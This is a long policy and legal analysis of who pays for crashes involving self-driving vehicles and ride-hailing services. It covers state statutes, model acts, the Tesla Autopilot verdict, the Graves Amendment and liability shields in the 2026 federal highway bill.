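| The maker of the driving system | A defect, or under a stronger rule only careless driving | Owners, truckers and their insurers; victims' lawyers under the stronger rule |
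| A company that has registered as answerable for the system | Which company registered, and that the van broke a traffic rule | Police and state vehicle agencies; victims' lawyers if courts carry the rule over to injuries |
| Nobody new | A software defect, or carelessness by some human | Makers, especially against small claims |

Florida's courts have held since 1920 that an owner who lends out a car is liable for the borrower's careless driving, and a New York statute does much the same. To apply either rule to a self-driving car, a judge would have to decide whether software can be a borrower.

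The predictions in the last column are based on what each group would pay, but groups have not always asked for what was predicted. General Motors backed a Michigan rule in 2016 that made carmakers liable, and a year later it asked California for one that would have exempted them from liability in some cases.

### Protection from other people's conversions

The carmakers' first request was narrower than any of these rules. In 2012 the best-known self-driving cars were Toyota and Lexus models that Google had fitted with its own sensors and software. Carmakers feared that a victim would sue the company whose badge was on the car. That year their trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, complained that a California bill did not protect carmakers when someone else converted their cars without their consent.

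Florida had already passed such a protection, and Nevada, the District of Columbia and Michigan soon did too. Michigan passed its version as *Act No. 251* of 2013, and it is now part of the state's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*. If a victim sues over another person's conversion of a vehicle, the original maker "is not liable and must be dismissed", unless the defect existed when the vehicle left the factory.

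Ordinary product law already gives carmakers a good defence against later alterations, so the clause mainly helps them get out of a lawsuit earlier. Suppose a converter adds a motor that turns the steering column, and the column cracks after 60,000 miles. The converter blames the column, and the carmaker replies that the column was strong enough for a human driver. Without the clause, both companies would probably stay in the case until engineers had determined who was right. With it, the carmaker can seek dismissal first, perhaps before the victim's experts have seen its design files.

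California's 2012 law defines whoever converts a car to drive itself as the "manufacturer" of the autonomous technology, which gives the victim someone to sue without releasing anyone else from liability.

Michigan extended its protection in 2016. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (2016), makers of vehicles and of driving systems are immune when someone modifies their product without their consent. A companion act protects repair shops that follow the manufacturer's specifications. The first two grounds in the original conversion clause don't mention consent, so a carmaker that builds cars for a partner to convert, as several now do for robotaxi companies, could probably claim immunity under it.

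In 2017 GM proposed a broader rule, under which makers would not be responsible when an owner had not maintained the car to the maker's specifications. The Associated Press reported that California's vehicle regulators had taken up the suggestion. Consumer groups objected that a missed oil change could then excuse a fault in the software, and the final rules left the clause out.

Texas legislators probably removed such a clause from the state's 2017 self-driving law before passing it, leaving little record of the change. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) opens with a sponsor's statement that makers are not liable for modifications they did not approve, but its section-by-section summary of the final bill contains no such protection. Apparently nobody corrected the statement, and a carmaker's lawyer could still quote it to a judge.

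### Michigan's bargain with the carmakers

Michigan's 2016 laws let a carmaker run a public fleet of driverless taxis without state approval once it had certified its own compliance and notified the state. In exchange, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), the carmaker assumes liability for each incident in which the driving system is "at fault", subject to the state's no-fault insurance law. Under that law, a person's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages, and victims can sue for pain and suffering only after a death or a serious injury.

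The summary does not define "at fault". A victim's lawyer would take it to mean that the car drove badly. A carmaker would answer that software can be at fault only if it is defective, so the victim would still have to prove a defect. *Michigan's automated driving bills* (Robohub, 2016), written while the bills were pending, described them as "in desperate need of clarification".

GM, Ford, Google and Lyft supported all the bills. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Toyota were neutral on the fleet bill, which contained the liability clause. The Michigan Association for Justice, which represents the state's trial lawyers, was neutral on the whole package. The trial lawyers' neutrality makes sense if they thought the bills took away few claims and gave victims of fleet crashes a rich defendant. But Michigan Auto Law, a firm that represents crash victims, called for clearer accountability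 and much higher insurance minimums in *What about protecting driverless car accident victims?* (2016).

The bargain also limited competition, because only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could run such a fleet. After Waymo complained, legislators widened the definition to cover a company that had built vehicles meeting federal standards, tested them for at least a million miles on public roads and held $10 million in insurance. Waymo had driven more than 2.5 million miles by early 2017, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, since the company objected and the new wording fitted it.

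GM then took the model to other states. Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, reported that similar bills had appeared in at least five states, and that legislators in four said GM's lobbyists had asked them to sponsor one. GM's lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied that the bills came at GM's urging, but Michael Zalewski, a sponsor in Illinois, told Fox Business that GM had approached him. A Maryland senator who sponsored a bill said he had hoped the company would expand a local transmission plant. Lowy found donations of between $2,000 and $3,500 to each legislator or committee, which look too small to explain much.

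Other companies opposed GM's bill. At a meeting in Arizona, GM argued for it and everyone else argued against it, according to the state senator who chaired the transportation committee. A Colorado legislator declined to introduce the bill because she did not want to "pick winners and losers".

Tennessee did pass a version. Its House sponsor, William Lamberth, said he had consulted GM and others while drafting it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that the law kept some innovators out, while a nearly identical law in Georgia did not. But the Tennessee law's liability section contains no promise like Michigan's. GM's competitors had objected mainly to the limits on who could run a fleet, so most of the recorded argument was about those limits and very little was about crash victims.

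### Rules that settle who gets the ticket

Tennessee instead relied on existing law and protected the car's owner. Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2018), product liability and common law determine who pays for a crash. But if the automated driving system is fully engaged and someone has used it reasonably and followed the maker's instructions, the system counts as the driver when a court judges the owner's liability. A victim would then need a defect, or proof that the owner had misused the system, because careless driving by the car would not make the owner liable. The section does not settle who has to prove reasonable use. Its first paragraph also preserves every existing right and liability, so in a state where owners had previously been liable, a lawyer could argue that this paragraph conflicts with the rule treating the system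 as the driver.

The same act redefined "person" in the motor vehicle code to include an engaged driving system, as The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* pointed out. The system has no assets or insurance of its own.

Most other states began with a more modest problem. A police officer who stops an empty car has nobody to cite.

| Law | Who counts as the driver or operator | For what purpose | Who pays for an injury |
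|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2016 | The system | Traffic law | The maker, in its own fleet, if the system is at fault; otherwise existing law |
| Tennessee, 2017 | The system, if used properly | Traffic law and the owner's liability | Existing law |
| Texas, 2017 | The system's owner | Traffic law only | Existing law |
| Florida, 2019 | The system | The traffic chapter | Existing law |
| Texas, 2025 | The system | Traffic law and possibly more | Unstated |
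| California, 2012 and 2024 | The person in the driver's seat, or whoever engaged the system | The self-driving chapter; police send notices to the maker | Existing law |

Florida's 2012 law treated whoever switched on the self-driving system as the car's operator, even if that person was outside the car. A robotaxi passenger who pressed "start" might therefore have counted as the operator. The state's 2019 law made the software the operator instead.

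California's 2024 law, which took effect in July 2026, lets an officer send the maker a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the maker must forward to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on whether the department considers it when reviewing the maker's permit.

Under Texas's 2017 rule, the owner of the driving system was the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law, which kept the rule out of injury lawsuits. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, enacted in 2025, makes the system itself the operator, "including" for that purpose. This wording lets a company argue that the software is the operator in injury lawsuits too, leaving no person or company to sue for careless operation. A victim would reply that legislators would not abolish a claim just by using the word "including".

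Under the 2025 law, citations for vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5 go to the owner or, for a commercial driverless fleet, to the company that holds the state's authorization. At Level 3, a human must take over on request. The law's definition of a driving system includes Level 3, so the system is the operator while engaged, but the law does not specify who receives a Level 3 car's speeding ticket.

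These details affect lawsuits as well as tickets, because in most states a breach of traffic law either establishes negligence or counts as evidence of it. If the maker is the legal driver, the woman in the sedan can use the red-light violation against the maker. If the software is the legal driver, she can prove the violation but may have no one to sue for it.

### A company that volunteers to be the driver

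The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft model statutes, offered a different, three-step answer in its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019).

1. A company declares to the state that it is an "automated-driving provider". It must have helped develop a driving system, filed a safety self-assessment with NHTSA, or registered there as a manufacturer. It swears, under penalty of perjury, that it has sufficient evidence that its vehicles can obey the rules of the road.
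2. The provider designates the vehicles for which it will answer.
3. The owner registers the vehicle. The state may refuse any automated vehicle without a provider, so few people would buy one.

While the system is engaged, the provider is the exclusive driver, so it gets any speeding ticket. The commission preferred this to naming the software as the driver, explaining that companies rather than computers will drive automated vehicles.

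The act is less clear about injuries. It does not bar remedies under other law, so victims can still bring product liability claims. One clause makes the provider responsible for any violation of the rules of the road, while another requires only "reasonable steps" to comply. An injured pedestrian's lawyer would cite the first clause as proof of negligence, and the provider's lawyer would cite the second in its defense. A state that adopted the act could prevent this dispute by adding that a victim may sue the provider as if it were a human driver.

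In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised most of the act but warned that a rental company might not qualify as a provider and so could not run a fleet. This seems mistaken, because the company would only need to buy cars whose maker had agreed to be the provider, an arrangement the commission's comments describe for individual buyers. The institute also complained, accurately, that the act did not stop cities from writing their own rules.

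Washington legislators introduced the act as House Bill 2470 in 2020, and the Washington State House Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis* describes its registration scheme. Comments collected by the Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group called it a good general framework that lacked important safety details, and said regulating deployment was "not urgent". The bill did not pass, and nobody needed to defeat it, because almost no one was selling the vehicles it covered and carmakers had little reason to push for a law that would make them volunteer for liability.

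### The contests of 2025 and 2026

News From The States' *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* counted 67 bills on autonomous vehicles in 25 states in 2025. Much of the recent lobbying has been about whether a human must be on board, the issue unions care about most, rather than who pays for crashes.

The liability question came up most directly in Texas. In March 2025 a House member filed *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025), which would have made the maker of the driving system the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability" in a collision. A victim could then have sued the maker much as she would sue a careless driver. The bill did not become law, and the 2025 act contains nothing like it.

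There is little record of what each group wanted. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) covers a 2 April hearing on a separate Senate bill on self-driving rules. GM testified for the bill, Waymo registered in favor, and Uber sent written support. Tesla and the self-driving industry's association testified "on" the bill, meaning neither for nor against it. The president of the Texas Trial Lawyers Association also registered "on" it but did not testify.

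The final rules passed in a different bill, which began as a trucking measure. At a hearing on 23 April, the trial lawyers opposed that bill and Texans for Lawsuit Reform supported it. Legislators apparently had not yet added the self-driving provisions, so these positions are weak evidence of what either group thought of those provisions. Makers avoided the stronger rule, but the witness lists do not show that they had to fight for that result or that the trial lawyers tried hard to prevent it.

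In New York, Governor Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February. Transport unions and taxi drivers had opposed it, and her office said the legislature did not support it. It is hard to tell whether the unions influenced legislators, since those with many taxi drivers and few robotaxi customers in their districts had their own reasons to oppose the plan. In Massachusetts, Teamsters turned out against Waymo at Boston's City Council in 2025, and councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in each vehicle.

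Unions have had less success with governors in other states. Colorado's Jared Polis, like Newsom in California before him, vetoed a bill that would have required a driver in autonomous commercial vehicles. Later, in August 2026, the Teamsters in California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over its new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

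None of these fights produced a new rule on who pays for injuries. Unions demand an operator on board to save jobs, but that requirement would also help victims' lawyers, because victims could sue the operator for negligence and the operator's employer would be vicariously liable.

### Naming the software as the driver

At the federal level, the problem seen with traffic tickets first arose in equipment rules. Some NHTSA standards refer to the driver, for instance by requiring certain controls to be within the driver's reach. In a February 2016 letter to Google, the agency agreed to interpret "driver" in several of these standards as the self-driving system. This interpretation helped companies that wanted to build cars without steering wheels, but it had no bearing on lawsuits.

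The January 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives contained a similar sentence in brackets, which drafters use for unsettled wording. It would have treated the driving system as "the driver of a vehicle" whenever the system was engaged. In a letter published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates, the signers called this a blow to accountability. They wrote that nobody can ticket software or suspend its license, and that no court can hold it responsible for negligence. They feared that makers would escape thousands of state laws that regulate drivers, and asked Congress to name the system's maker as the driver instead.

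The critics were right to worry about negligence claims, but they overstated the sentence's effect in two ways. Victims would still have had someone to sue, because a claim against the maker for a defective product does not depend on who the driver was. The sentence threatened the cheaper claim, for careless driving. It also would not have bound state judges applying a state traffic code, because it belonged to a list of definitions that applied only to a few sections of the federal vehicle safety law. A company could still have quoted it as a sign of what Congress thought.

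The February substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives defines the driving system as hardware and software but does not say who the driver is. Critics could count that as a success, though it only returns the question to the states. Victims in Texas would still face a statute that names the software, and victims in Tennessee would still face one that protects the owner. Neither text included the signers' own proposal to name the maker.

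### Holding the maker to a careful driver's standard

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) and other papers, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would pay when the computer driver breaches that duty, roughly as an employer pays for an employee's negligence. To show a breach, the victim would compare what the vehicle did with what an attentive, competent person would have done in its place. She could still bring a product liability claim.

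This restores the inexpensive careless-driving claim that the woman in the sedan would have had against a human driver. It is close to what AAJ wants when it asks that a specific entity take responsibility for safe driving.

Courts might hold manufacturers liable for a self-driving car's negligence without a statute. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued GM over a collision with one of its self-driving Chevrolet Bolts in San Francisco. He alleged that the car had driven negligently, not that it was defective. In its formal answer, GM accepted that the Bolt had to use reasonable care, and the parties settled within months. The case set no precedent, and a company facing hundreds of claims might be less willing to accept that duty.

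Makers object that the rule judges each crash alone and ignores the crashes that the system prevented. Suppose human drivers cause five crashes over some distance, four of them through carelessness. A driving system has two crashes over the same distance, one of which a careful human would have avoided. The system is much safer, but its maker pays for one crash, while carmakers used to pay for almost none. Widen and Koopman's side can reasonably answer that a human driver who causes a crash by running a red light is fully liable even after thirty clean years, and that the number of careless crashes in the example falls from four to one. The maker can include the cost of that crash in the price of the car or the ride, whereas buyers used to pay for four through insurance.

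A second objection is that software and people fail differently. A system may brake for a plastic bag that a person would ignore, and it may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no person could have seen. A careful-human standard treats braking for the bag as a failure, but it excuses the system for failing to avoid the pedestrian, even if its sensors had detected her. So the proposal has to leave product liability in place. Makers then face both kinds of claim, and they would have reason to ask for the new kind to replace product liability.

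An employer can retrain or dismiss a driver, but a maker that sold a car twelve years ago may not know whether its third owner has replaced a cracked sensor or installed updates. GM's maintenance clause in California was a crude response to that problem. A narrower clause would require the maker to pay the victim in full, then let it recover the money from an owner who had ignored a clear warning. The problem hardly arises with fleets, so a state could reasonably start with them, as Michigan did.

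Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin go further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They propose that once highly automated vehicles make up a quarter of those on the road, their makers should pay for all injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, without proof of carelessness. This would avoid arguments over what a careful human would have done, but makers would also pay for crashes that nobody could have avoided.

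### When a human shares the driving: Benavides v. Tesla

All of these rules assume that the software was driving. At Level 2, a human is the driver even while the car steers itself, and juries have to divide the blame.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims' side, who took Tesla before a federal jury in Miami on claims of defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla answered that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he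 had admitted not watching the road.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, and set the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In a state that lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one defendant, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million before punitive damages, and then had to recover McGee's share from McGee.

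The two sides also disagreed about how to apply a pretrial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla multiplied only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million and bring the total to nearly $170 million. The plaintiffs multiplied the full $129 million, which would set the cap at $387 million and leave the verdict unchanged.

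*Benavides* shows that a driver's admitted carelessness need not end the case against the maker, and that the percentage of fault may matter less than the punitive award. One verdict does not establish how juries will behave, however, and two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. A careful-driver rule would have changed little in *Benavides*, because the driver was human and plainly careless. The victims needed a product liability claim, and they had to pay for the experts it requires.

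Level 3 will be harder, because responsibility moves from the software to the human during the trip. Widen and Koopman would keep the maker responsible for a short period after the car asks the human to take over, so that it could not avoid responsibility by handing back control a second before impact. The model act leaves the hardest of these cases to the courts, but notes that a judge may treat the system as still driving when a human grabs the wheel to avoid a danger the system created.

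Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. That court's reading of Florida product law would guide federal trial judges in the state, but Florida's own courts would not have to follow it.

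## Limiting the liability of fleet owners, truckers and ride-hailing companies

Congress has never decided who pays when self-driving software causes a crash, but it has several times considered protecting one kind of company from one kind of claim. These protections affect fewer victims than a general limit on lawsuits would, and they usually leave victims someone else to sue. Congress passed one for car-rental companies in 2005. In May 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee added three more to its highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act.

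### The Graves Amendment

In most states, a rental company paid for a customer's crash only if the company itself had been careless. A few places, including New York, Connecticut, Rhode Island and the District of Columbia, made a vehicle's owner pay for the negligence of anyone who drove it with permission. In those places, a pedestrian hit by a careless renter could collect from the rental company without proving that the company had done anything wrong. Leasing companies faced the same risk, and some carmakers' finance arms stopped leasing cars in New York.

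Rental and leasing companies formed a coalition, the Vehicle Renting and Leasing Fairness Alliance, to end this liability. Representative Sam Graves, a Missouri Republican, offered their proposal as an amendment to a highway bill, but the House rejected it by voice vote on 1 April 2004, as Auto Rental News (2004) reported. He offered it again the next year, and the House adopted it by 218 votes to 201. It became law in August 2005 as part of a highway act known as SAFETEA-LU. By then, senators who opposed the amendment could defeat it only by voting against highway funding for every state.

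Under the Graves Amendment, now section 30106 of Title 49, a company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is not liable under state law merely because it owns the vehicle, as long as neither it nor an affiliate was negligent or committed a crime. States may still set insurance requirements. The copy of the statute in the Obama White House archives defines "owner" to include anyone who holds title, so a bank that finances leases also qualifies.

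Victims' lawyers first tried the exception for state insurance laws. In *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental* (2008), they argued that Florida's rule making owners pay for other people's driving was a "financial responsibility" law, which the amendment preserves. The federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed, holding that the phrase covers only insurance requirements and the penalties for ignoring them. Minnesota's highest court reached a similar result in 2010, and Florida's did in 2011.

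The negligence exception has been more useful to victims. A rental company can still be liable for renting to a visibly drunk customer or for sending out a car with worn brakes, but courts have generally not required it to research a customer's driving record. The amendment removes only the liability that comes from ownership, so an employer that owns its delivery vans is still liable for its drivers' negligence.

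If the bakery in the earlier example had leased its driverless van, the woman in the sedan could not sue the leasing company simply for owning it, but she could sue if the company had agreed to maintain the sensors and neglected them. A robotaxi company might try to get the same protection by having one subsidiary own its cars and lease them to another. But the protection does not apply when an affiliate of the owner is negligent, so the subsidiary that owned the cars could be sued if the one running them was careless.

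In May 2010 Representative Bruce Braley of Iowa, a former president of his state's trial lawyers' association, tried to repeal the amendment through a vehicle safety bill. The Truck Renting and Leasing Association and its allies, which according to Auto Rental News included vehicle manufacturers, opposed him. Automotive Fleet (2010) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee finished its work on the bill without his proposal. Trial lawyers could not undo the amendment even though Democrats then controlled the House and it had passed only narrowly five years earlier.

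### Two extensions for vehicle owners

Graves now chairs the committee that wrote the 2026 highway bill. In May, the committee approved two changes to his 2005 law, each by a vote of 36 to 28.

The first would protect "peer-to-peer" car sharing, in which people rent out their own cars through an app such as Turo. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would free the car's owner and the app company from state and local claims that rest only on owning the car or taking part in the sharing. The protection must be "consistent with" the 2005 law, so the exception for negligence should remain. About 30 states already have a similar rule, according to *Time to clip the wings of the car crash lawyers*, an article by the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that campaigned for the change. If someone shared a self-driving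 car this way in Florida, the owner would probably avoid liability under the state's old rule on lending out a car, and the victim would have to seek compensation from the car's maker.

The second, the Bresnahan amendment on optional equipment, narrows the negligence exception. A lessor could no longer be held negligent for buying trucks without automatic braking if federal standards did not require it.

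### Makers of driverless trucks would take on the driver's duties

The same highway bill would increase the liability of commercial vehicle manufacturers. Sidley quotes a provision under which the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 commercial vehicle must normally "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver" while the vehicle is operating. The definition of a commercial vehicle mainly covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, along with those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, and excludes most robotaxis.

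Sidley's lawyers conclude that the maker would count as the driver for liability purposes. If the bakery's van were heavy enough and operated in interstate commerce, the woman in the sedan could argue that its maker had breached a driver's duty to stop at a red light, without having to find the flaw in the code. Texas legislators let a bill with much the same effect die in 2025.

The provision does not change strict liability or existing common-law defences, so the maker could still argue that she had been speeding. The quoted words impose a duty without specifying that a victim may sue over it, so state courts would have to decide whether one could. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* concludes that the liability question "stays in front of a jury".

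This is not a rule of vicarious liability, although the Consumer Choice Center describes it as one. It would affect trucking companies indirectly. A company that buys a driverless truck would have no driver whose negligence it must pay for, and the new duty would give victims another defendant to sue. The company would still be liable for its own mistakes, such as skipping an inspection. At Level 3, the bill requires a human in the driver's seat who is ready to take over, so the trucking company would also still be liable for that person's negligence.

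The freight industry had good reason to accept this. *Statements of Support for the BUILD America 250 Act*, from the Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, lists the Truckload Carriers Association, the freight brokers' association and the association of truck and engine makers among the bill's backers.

The makers of self-driving trucks had less obvious reasons to agree. They got a federal standard and would certify their own compliance with it. They also got relief from a rule that requires someone to place warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. AVIA, whose members include Uber and Waymo, singled out this change for praise. Makers would have faced product liability suits over serious crashes anyway, so the new duty would cost them most in smaller crashes. Don Burnette, who runs the truck developer Kodiak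 AI, thanked Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, for advocating for the provisions, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from Fong's office.

Makers did not get everything they wanted. Rep. Vince Fong's AMERICA DRIVES Act, as published by his office (2025), would have let Level 4 and 5 trucks run between states without even a remote driver. The committee's text instead requires a person on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a bus carries mainly children. Representative Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, wanted to temporarily require one on automated public transit vehicles too, but the committee rejected the idea.

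The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary, *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, does not mention the manufacturer's duty. Hardly anyone seems to have fought over that duty, although it may matter more to future crash victims than anything else in the bill.

### The Fong amendment

Fong also sponsored the bill's most disputed liability provision, a shield for "network companies" whose apps connect customers with drivers. It would cover delivery services as well as Uber and Lyft. The committee adopted it in the early hours of 22 May by 35 votes to 30, almost entirely along party lines, according to Maclachlan, in *Federal proposal backed by Uber could dramatically limit lawsuits over driver crashes*. (AMPO's tracker has 35 to 31, but on at least one other amendment its count differs slightly from the committee's official record.)

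The version that Fong filed on 20 May, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Fong of California* (2026), would add a section directly after the Graves Amendment. Under it, state law could not make a network company liable for harm from an app-based driver's use of a vehicle "by reason of" any of the following:

- running the app, or being the company affiliated with the driver;
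- owing the duties of a common carrier, which is a business that transports the public, such as a bus line, and which many states hold to a higher standard of care;
- owing a "non-delegable" duty, meaning one that a company cannot avoid by hiring a contractor.

The company would lose this protection if it was grossly negligent or committed a crime. The committee adopted a revised version with the same two exceptions, according to Semafor's *Lawmakers want rideshare liability shield dropped* (2026).

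Fong's amendment is broader than the Graves Amendment of 2005, which its supporters say it updates. A rental company loses its protection through ordinary negligence, while Uber would lose its protection only through gross negligence, which usually means something close to recklessness. The Graves Amendment removes liability based on ownership but leaves employers' liability in place. Fong's applies even if the driver is the company's employee, so a state could not restore victims' claims by reclassifying drivers as employees. Both let states require insurance, but under Fong's a state could only penalize a company that failed to carry it, not make the company pay the victim.

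### Uber's argument about insurance

Uber's spokesman said ride-hailing companies are too often sued "simply because of their high insurance coverage", even when nobody alleges they were at fault (Short 2026, *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook*). The complaint has a real basis, since many drivers carry small policies, while California, New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts require $1 million of coverage for each ride-hailing trip, according to the Consumer Choice Center.

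But the amendment leaves those insurance requirements in place. A passenger with $60,000 in damages could still sue the driver and collect from the same policy. Uber would no longer be a defendant, which would save it some legal fees, but it would still buy the insurance. Uber would save most when damages exceed the policy limit or the policy doesn't apply. Vehicle policies rarely pay for a deliberate assault, so assault victims would often be left with a claim against a driver who can't pay.

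The Consumer Choice Center cites Florida as evidence that fares would fall. After a 2020 law on ride-hailing liability and a 2023 overhaul of injury lawsuits, the share of an Uber fare that pays for required insurance dropped two percentage points in a year. The 2023 law changed nearly every crash lawsuit in Florida, so the drop cannot show how much a shield for ride-hailing companies alone would save.

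### Whether the company's own negligence still counts

Ross Marchand argues that the amendment "does not protect them from the consequences of their own corporate negligence" (Marchand (2026), in *Groups Pedal Misinformation About Ridesharing Reforms*). Suppose a passenger tells Uber that a driver kept nodding off, Uber does nothing, and the driver falls asleep and crashes a week later. Ignoring one complaint might be negligence but probably not gross negligence.

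Marchand would reply that this claim rests on Uber's own failure, so the company is not liable "by reason of" running an app. A judge could accept that. But if all claims for the company's own carelessness were allowed without it, the exception for gross negligence would add little. Courts have relied on the matching exception in the Graves Amendment to allow claims for a rental company's own negligence. A judge who relied on the exception here in the same way might allow only claims for gross negligence.

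Fong could have avoided the doubt with wording like that in two other proposals. The Consumer Choice Center's would have preserved "every direct-negligence claim", and Missouri's *HB 1648* would protect a ride-hailing company only if it was "not negligent under law". Marchand's description fits either of those better than it fits Fong's text.

### What the opponents claimed

AAJ called the provision immunity for Uber "when passengers are sexually assaulted or catastrophically hurt". It also published a letter from nearly 1,900 people who said Uber drivers had assaulted or abused them. The Democratic Women's Caucus' *Letter opposing rideshare immunity amendment that endangers women and survivors* (2026), sent to the Speaker on 10 June with 128 signers by Short's count, asked him to remove the provision before the bill reached the House floor. A group of 21 members from both parties made the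 same request on 1 July, led by Derek Tran, a California Democrat and former consumer lawyer, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. More than 275 women state legislators also signed a letter, according to Colorado Newsline's *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws*.

Whether the shield covers assaults depends on whether they count as harm that "results or arises out of the use, operation, or possession of a motor vehicle". Courts in insurance cases have disagreed about whether an assault inside a car arises from the car's use. But common-carrier law is one of the main ways for a passenger to hold a company liable for a driver's assault, and Fong's text explicitly mentions it. The opponents' reading is therefore plausible, and one sentence excluding assault would have ruled it out. A federal jury recently ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to an Arizona passenger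 who said that her driver raped her. The amendment would probably bar a similar verdict if it rested on Uber's responsibility for the driver and not on Uber's own misconduct.

Other criticisms went too far. *Bipartisan letter to leadership on rideshare immunity*, published by Rep. Derek Tran's office, warns of immunity from "any injury, sexual assault, and fatality case", but its quotation of the amendment replaces "by reason of" and the list of protected grounds with an ellipsis. A company that ignored repeated warnings about a driver might well be grossly negligent and so lose its protection.

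The filed text covers only actions "commenced on or after" the date of enactment, but it would apply to them even if the harm occurred earlier. A survivor who had not yet sued could therefore lose a claim she already had. This is one of the text's harshest effects, because many people take years to report an assault. Alex Stack of the Alliance Against Corporate Abuse said in a news story reposted by Consumer Watchdog that Uber's lawyers could use the amendment to defeat lawsuits already under way, but the filed text does not cover those.

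### Driverless rides

The Fong amendment probably would not cover a crash in an ordinary robotaxi. Its shield applies to harm from the use of a vehicle "by an app-based driver", defined as "an individual". The Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about another statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The amendment separately defines "person" to include corporations, which suggests the drafters knew the difference. If Uber dispatched a Waymo car and it hit a cyclist, neither Waymo nor its software would be an app-based driver, so Uber could not use the shield.

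A car that someone owns personally is harder to classify. Suppose a Tesla owner lets her car carry paying passengers by itself while she is at work. She is an individual, arguably using a "personal" vehicle to provide rides through Tesla's network. So Tesla could claim the shield for running the network, though not for making the software, and the victim would then have to prove a defect. A human safety driver in an Uber-dispatched robotaxi might also count as an app-based driver.

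As a result, a passenger hurt by a human driver's carelessness could not hold Uber vicariously liable, but a passenger hurt in a driverless car could still bring any claim against the company that state law allowed. Uber would then have a reason to ask Congress for the same protection for driverless cars. Changing "an individual" to "a person" would provide most of that protection, because the wording would then cover companies that run fleets.

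### Why some shields pass more easily

| Shield | What it blocks | What defeats it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves Amendment | Liability for owning a rented vehicle | Negligence or crime | Law since 2005 |
| Car sharing | Liability for owning or sharing a car | Probably the same | Committee adopted it, 36–28 |
| Optional equipment | Claims that a lessor should have added equipment | A federal standard requiring the equipment | Committee adopted it, 36–28 |
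| Fong amendment | Liability for app-based drivers | Gross negligence or crime | Committee adopted it, 35–30 |
| Trailer guards | Punitive damages against trailer makers | A guard below the federal standard | Committee rejected it, 30–34 |

Fong's proposal passed even though it could leave some victims with almost nothing, while the trailer proposal, which would have left victims their full compensation, lost. The amount of protection alone does not explain these votes. Fong's proposal was helped by a sponsor on the committee, a Republican majority and a connection to an existing law, but the trailer makers also had the first two. According to AMPO, Representative Pete Stauber withdrew a proposal to set a standard for choosing trucking companies, which would have helped freight brokers.

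Liability shields seem most likely to succeed when another defendant can pay and the victims are hard to picture. The 2005 law also changed the rules in only a few places, so most members of Congress had no state law to defend. The car-sharing and leasing amendments attracted far less public opposition than Fong's. Assault survivors made his amendment a national issue within weeks, and two of the assault cases had already produced verdicts against Uber. AAJ had few injured robotaxi passengers to point to in 2018, but it could now publish survivors' statements. Republicans such as Luna could side with survivors more comfortably than with trial lawyers.

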